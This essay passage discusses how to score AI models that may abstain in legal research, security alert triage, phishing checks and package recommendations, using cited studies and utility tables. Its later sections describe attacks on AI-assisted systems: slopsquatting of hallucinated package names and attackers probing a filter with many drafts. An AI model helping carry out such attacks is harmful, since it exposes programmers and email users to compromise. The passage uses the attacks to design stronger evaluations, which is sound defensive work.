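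If a correct deadline is worth 1 to the tenant and a wrong one is worth −19, the model's confidence threshold for answering depends on what she would do without an answer. If she would call the court clerk, which is worth 0, the threshold is 0.95, the same as in the parent's case. If she would do nothing and lose by default, silence is nearly as bad as a wrong date, and valuing it at −18 lowers the threshold to 0.05.

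### Legal research tools rescored

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools on 202 questions. Each tool finds legal documents and uses a language model to write an answer from them. They called a response accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, and hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted refusals, irrelevant answers, and correct answers without the necessary citations as incomplete.

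In the last two columns below, an accurate response scores 1, an incomplete one scores 0 and a hallucinated one scores −L. The hallucinated share is 100% minus the accurate and incomplete shares.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Utility at L = 1 | Utility at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 0.09 | −0.57 |
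| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 0.02 | −0.34 |

Lexis+ AI scores highest of the three at any penalty. It beats a tool that never answers only while the penalty is below about 3.8, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.79. This falls well short of what the tenant needs. Practical Law scores higher than Westlaw once the penalty exceeds about 1.5, but at those penalties both score below zero.

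Practical Law gave many incomplete responses, but its other answers were no safer than those of the other tools. Excluding incomplete responses, 47% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues attribute its low response rate to its smaller library, which contains only articles by the publisher's own lawyers. Its incomplete responses therefore probably reflect gaps in the library more than doubt about the answer.

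Scoring every incomplete response as 0 is debatable. A correct answer without a citation is of little use to a lawyer who needs an authority to cite, but the tenant might value it as much as a cited one. If half of Practical Law's incomplete responses were correct but uncited and earned full credit, its utility at a penalty of 3 would rise from −0.34 to −0.03. The published totals don't separate these answers from refusals.

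Whether a response counted as an answer or an abstention also depended on wording. When a question had a false premise, "I cannot find any information on this topic" counted as correct, while "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" counted as a refusal.

These error rates don't measure how often the tools err in ordinary use, because the questions were deliberately hard and a single false statement made a whole response count as hallucinated. That rule puts Westlaw at a disadvantage, since its answers averaged 350 words, twice as many as Practical Law's. The tools have also changed since 2024.

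### When the right authority is missing

Newer tests remove the correct answer and check whether the model still picks one of the wrong ones. Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions in which a model must pick a cited case's holding (what the case decided) from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The model could also choose a sixth option, that none of the holdings applied.

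Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the altered passages. But it also chose "none" in 26% of the passages where the correct holding was present, while every ordinary model did so in fewer than 8%.

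The value of that caution depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary human review. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary models, Jev avoided about 129 wrong citations in the altered passages and added at least 660 needless abstentions in the others. On these figures alone, Jev is the better choice only if a wrong citation is at least five times as bad as a needless review. The ratio is lower if some of those abstentions replaced wrong picks. If only one passage in ten lacked its correct holding, instead of almost one in three, the ratio would rise to about 21. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of the true ratio.

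A firm could also use both kinds of model. When Demir accepted an ordinary model's answer only if a decision model agreed, and sent the remaining passages to a person, wrong citations fell by half.

Statutes cause a similar problem, because one law often relies on a definition in another. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions about Korean fire-safety rules, each needing two linked documents to answer. The models saw either both documents or only the first, and could always answer that the information was insufficient. The table below gives the results as utilities. Its last two columns assume that the second document is missing for half of the questions, as might happen if a search tool failed to find it.

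| Model | Both documents, L = 1 | Both documents, L = 3 | Half missing, L = 1 | Half missing, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.46 |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.09 | −0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.08 | −0.56 |

With both documents, Qwen3-32B answered 86.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 85.2%, but Qwen3-32B was wrong on 9.5% and GPT-4o on only 1.3%. GPT-4o scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.1. Chae and colleagues call GPT-4o overly conservative because it declined 13% of questions it had the documents to answer, but that caution looks sensible at a penalty of 3. When the second document was missing, even GPT-4o answered 28% of the time.

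Further training on legal text made the two Qwen models more accurate when they had both documents but worse at abstaining when one was missing. A law firm that buys a model specialised in law should therefore also test it on questions with missing documents.

John and colleagues gave three chatbots 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got 53 right, and four of its seven errors had a confidence of 9 or 10. Meta AI got 41 right, and all 19 of its errors had a confidence of 9 or 10, so withholding answers with a confidence below 9 would not have removed any of them. The study's main measure divides confident errors by all cases, so it doesn't measure how often a confident answer is wrong.

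Of these studies, Demir's plot of wrong citations against needless reviews comes closest to a risk–coverage curve. There seems to be no published curve or utility score for written legal advice. To produce one, researchers would need a confidence score for every answer, including those the model would withhold. They would also need several lawyers to judge the answers, and an estimate of the harm from each error and from declining to answer. The questions should come from people without lawyers, in their own words.

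### When lawyers disagree

All of these scores assume that someone can tell which answers are correct. In *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exam questions, three legal experts each gave the same 50 answers a mark out of 10, and their marks differed by an average of 1.95 points. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), which tests whether models can label how a later case treated an earlier one, warns that some "incorrect" labels are legally acceptable. For example, a model loses the point for choosing "criticized by" when the reference label is "disagreed with by".

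Breaking the grading into smaller questions seems to help graders agree. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers judged whether a piece of reasoning covered each legal issue and whether it was correct. Their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. CaseHOLD avoids most of the disagreement because its only question is which holding the court wrote, which is much narrower than the tenant's question.

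Inconsistent grading limits what a test can show. When a fourth evaluator regraded 48 of the responses that Magesh and colleagues had collected, the new labels matched the originals in 41 cases (85.4%). A firm can't use labels that vary this much to show that fewer than 5% of a tool's answers are wrong.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each important claim by whether its legal authority supports it for the relevant place, date and court. A dissenting opinion can't support the same claim as a statute in force. This gives graders a workable definition of "correct" where the law is settled.

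Where the law is unsettled, the correct answer is to say so. Suppose 60% of housing lawyers would tell a tenant that she has a defence and 40% that she doesn't. If "correct" means that a randomly chosen lawyer would agree, a calibrated model can have at most 60% confidence in either answer, and at a threshold of 0.75 it should give neither. But it could have near-total confidence in the answer "lawyers disagree about this, and most think you have a defence", which is far more useful to her than "I don't know".

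A test has to allow models to answer that the law is uncertain. One of the cases used by John and colleagues depended on a ruling that India's Supreme Court had withdrawn, which left the legal question unsettled. They wanted models to flag the uncertainty, but in their prompt they required a "definitive verdict". Meta AI gave one, with a confidence of 10. This was a bad answer, but it followed the instructions.

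### Closing a security alert

Companies that monitor their networks must decide many times a day whether to close a security alert as harmless or investigate it. Most alerts are harmless. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a closed alert may get no further review, so wrongly closing one can let an attack continue unseen, while a needless escalation wastes an analyst's time. Too many escalations are also dangerous. *CORTEX* (2025) cites Target, an American retailer that suffered a breach even though its security software had raised alerts.

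When a model screens security alerts, closing an alert counts as answering and sending it to an analyst counts as deferring. Suppose a correct closure earns 1 point because it saves an analyst one check, and closing a real attack loses 199 points. If a check takes 15 minutes, a missed attack is then as bad as about 50 hours of wasted work, which is a low estimate for a serious breach. With these scores, the model should close an alert only if the probability that it is harmless exceeds 0.995.

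Suppose also that the model flags 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless alerts, and closes the rest. The table compares a quiet day with a day when attacks are ten times as common.

| Per 1,000 alerts | Quiet day (10 attacks) | Busy day (100 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent to analysts | 108 | 180 |
| Harmless alerts closed | 891 | 810 |
| Attacks closed | 1 | 10 |
| Share of closed alerts that are harmless | 99.9% | 98.8% |
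| Utility of the model | 0.69 | −1.18 |
| Utility of closing everything | −1.00 | −19.00 |

On the quiet day, closing everything is right 99% of the time, while the model's decisions are right only 90%. Closing everything therefore scores higher on accuracy, even though it misses every attack.

On the busy day, the model is as good as before at telling attacks from harmless alerts, but it should no longer close any alerts. Harmless alerts are nine times as likely as attacks to go unflagged, so the lack of a flag raises the odds that an alert is harmless ninefold. On the quiet day, those odds start at 99 to 1 and rise to 891 to 1. On the busy day, they start at 9 to 1 and rise only to 81 to 1, below the 199 to 1 that the penalty requires. A model calibrated in a quiet month will be overconfident when attacks increase.

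Sending every alert to an analyst scores 0 only if somebody checks them all. If analysts can check only 50 of the 1,000 and pick them at random, they will find an average of 0.5 attacks on the quiet day and 5 on the busy day. If they pick their 50 from the alerts the model flagged, they will find about 4 on the quiet day and 25 on the busy day. The model shouldn't close alerts on the busy day, but its flags should still determine which ones analysts check first.

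The right penalty also varies between companies. *REFINE* (2026), a triage system tested in a working security centre, learns from analysts' decisions because priorities and attitudes to risk differ between organisations and change quickly. For example, a cutoff that suits a retailer's test server may be too risky for a hospital's patient records.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a system that abstains under a formal error limit. A classifier gives each type of attack a probability, and a cutoff removes the unlikely types. If exactly one type remains, the system labels the alert; otherwise it defers to an analyst. Held-out alerts with known labels determine the cutoff for a chosen error rate. Because these alerts are all attacks, the limit covers errors in naming the type of attack, not errors in closing an alert as harmless.

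There seems to be no published risk–coverage curve for the decision to close a security alert. The data are hard to collect because a company that never reopens closed alerts doesn't learn which of them were attacks. Analysts would also have to check a random sample of closed alerts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of closed alerts are attacks, analysts would need to check about 600 without finding one, which would take twelve days for a team that can check 50 a day.

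### Emails and patches

When someone asks a model whether an email that appears to be from their bank is genuine, one wrong answer can do much more harm than the other. If the model calls a phishing email genuine, the person may lose their savings, whereas if it calls a genuine email phishing, they may only have to ring the bank. Suppose the first error loses 99 points and the second loses 1, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I can't tell" earns 0. The model should say "genuine" only if the probability of phishing is below 1%, and "phishing" only if it is above 50%. In between, it should say it can't tell and advise the person to ring the number on their card.

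A single confidence cutoff can't produce this policy. At a 5% probability of phishing, the model should abstain even though it is 95% sure that the email is genuine, but at 60% it should answer "phishing" even though it is much less sure. An evaluator therefore needs to report errors separately for "genuine" and "phishing" answers.

Deciding whether a software patch is urgent involves a similar trade-off. An unnecessary emergency patch interrupts a service and takes up staff time, while a delayed one may let an attacker in. Published risk–coverage curves and utilities seem to be lacking for language models' advice on both patches and phishing. A test of patch advice would need the model's answer and confidence on the day the flaw became public, based only on information available then. It would also need a later record of whether attackers exploited the flaw, and an estimate of the disruption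 from patching immediately. Flaws that nobody exploited because everyone patched quickly would be hard to score.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, pieces of code that others have published in public libraries. A language model may recommend a package that doesn't exist. If no one has registered the name, the installation fails and the programmer loses only a minute. But as *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) explains, an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

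The penalty for recommending an invented package can rise suddenly if an attacker registers its name, even though the model and the question haven't changed. Checking that the package exists then offers no protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names small models invented already existed in PyPI, the main public package repository for Python, as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

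The same study tested a checker that looks for suspicious packages as well as missing ones, then retries or passes the request to another model. Of 300 programming requests, 76% ended with code free of invented packages, and the share on which the system gave up fell from 79% to 28.7%. The 76% and 28.7% add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. Calculating a utility from them would also require knowing how often the system released a bad package, and how many of those packages were malicious rather than just missing.

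### Questions chosen by an attacker

Most tests don't account for attackers choosing questions that exploit the model's weaknesses. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 1% of phishing emails, and an attacker can test drafts against a copy of it. If each of 100 drafts has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The attacker can then send a draft that passed to thousands of people.

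An attacker can make a filter's risk rise as its coverage falls, the reverse of the usual risk–coverage curve. Say a filter calls 1,000 ordinary emails safe and is wrong about ten of them, a risk of 1%. If an attacker then adds 50 malicious emails, chosen because the filter is most confident that they are safe, the risk rises to 60/1,050, or 5.7%. If a company trusts only the 200 most confident verdicts, at least 50 of them are wrong, a risk of 25%. Raising the cutoff removes ordinary emails but leaves the attacker's in place. A conformal guarantee calculated on ordinary emails also fails, because the attacker's emails don't resemble the calibration set.

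Package names are especially vulnerable when confidence is measured by agreement between samples. An attacker can ask a public model the same programming question many times and register the invented names that recur. Those names get high confidence scores, so a programmer who trusts only consistent answers could install the attacker's package.

In *Names Can Hurt*, invented package names became more common as requests became more adversarial, which is some evidence that the choice of questions matters. The weaker of the two models tested refused only 60% of requests that directly baited it with a false package. Passing failed requests to another model from the same family fixed only 16.5% of them, and the paper suggests trying a model from a different family next. An attacker would then need a name that both models accept, which should be harder to find, though an attacker with access to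 both could still search for one.

An evaluator should draw a second risk–coverage curve, using questions that testers have chosen to make this model confidently wrong. The testers should have the same access as a real attacker, including the confidence scores if users can see them. The evaluator should also report how many attempts the testers made, because a model that does not fail in ten attempts may fail within a thousand.
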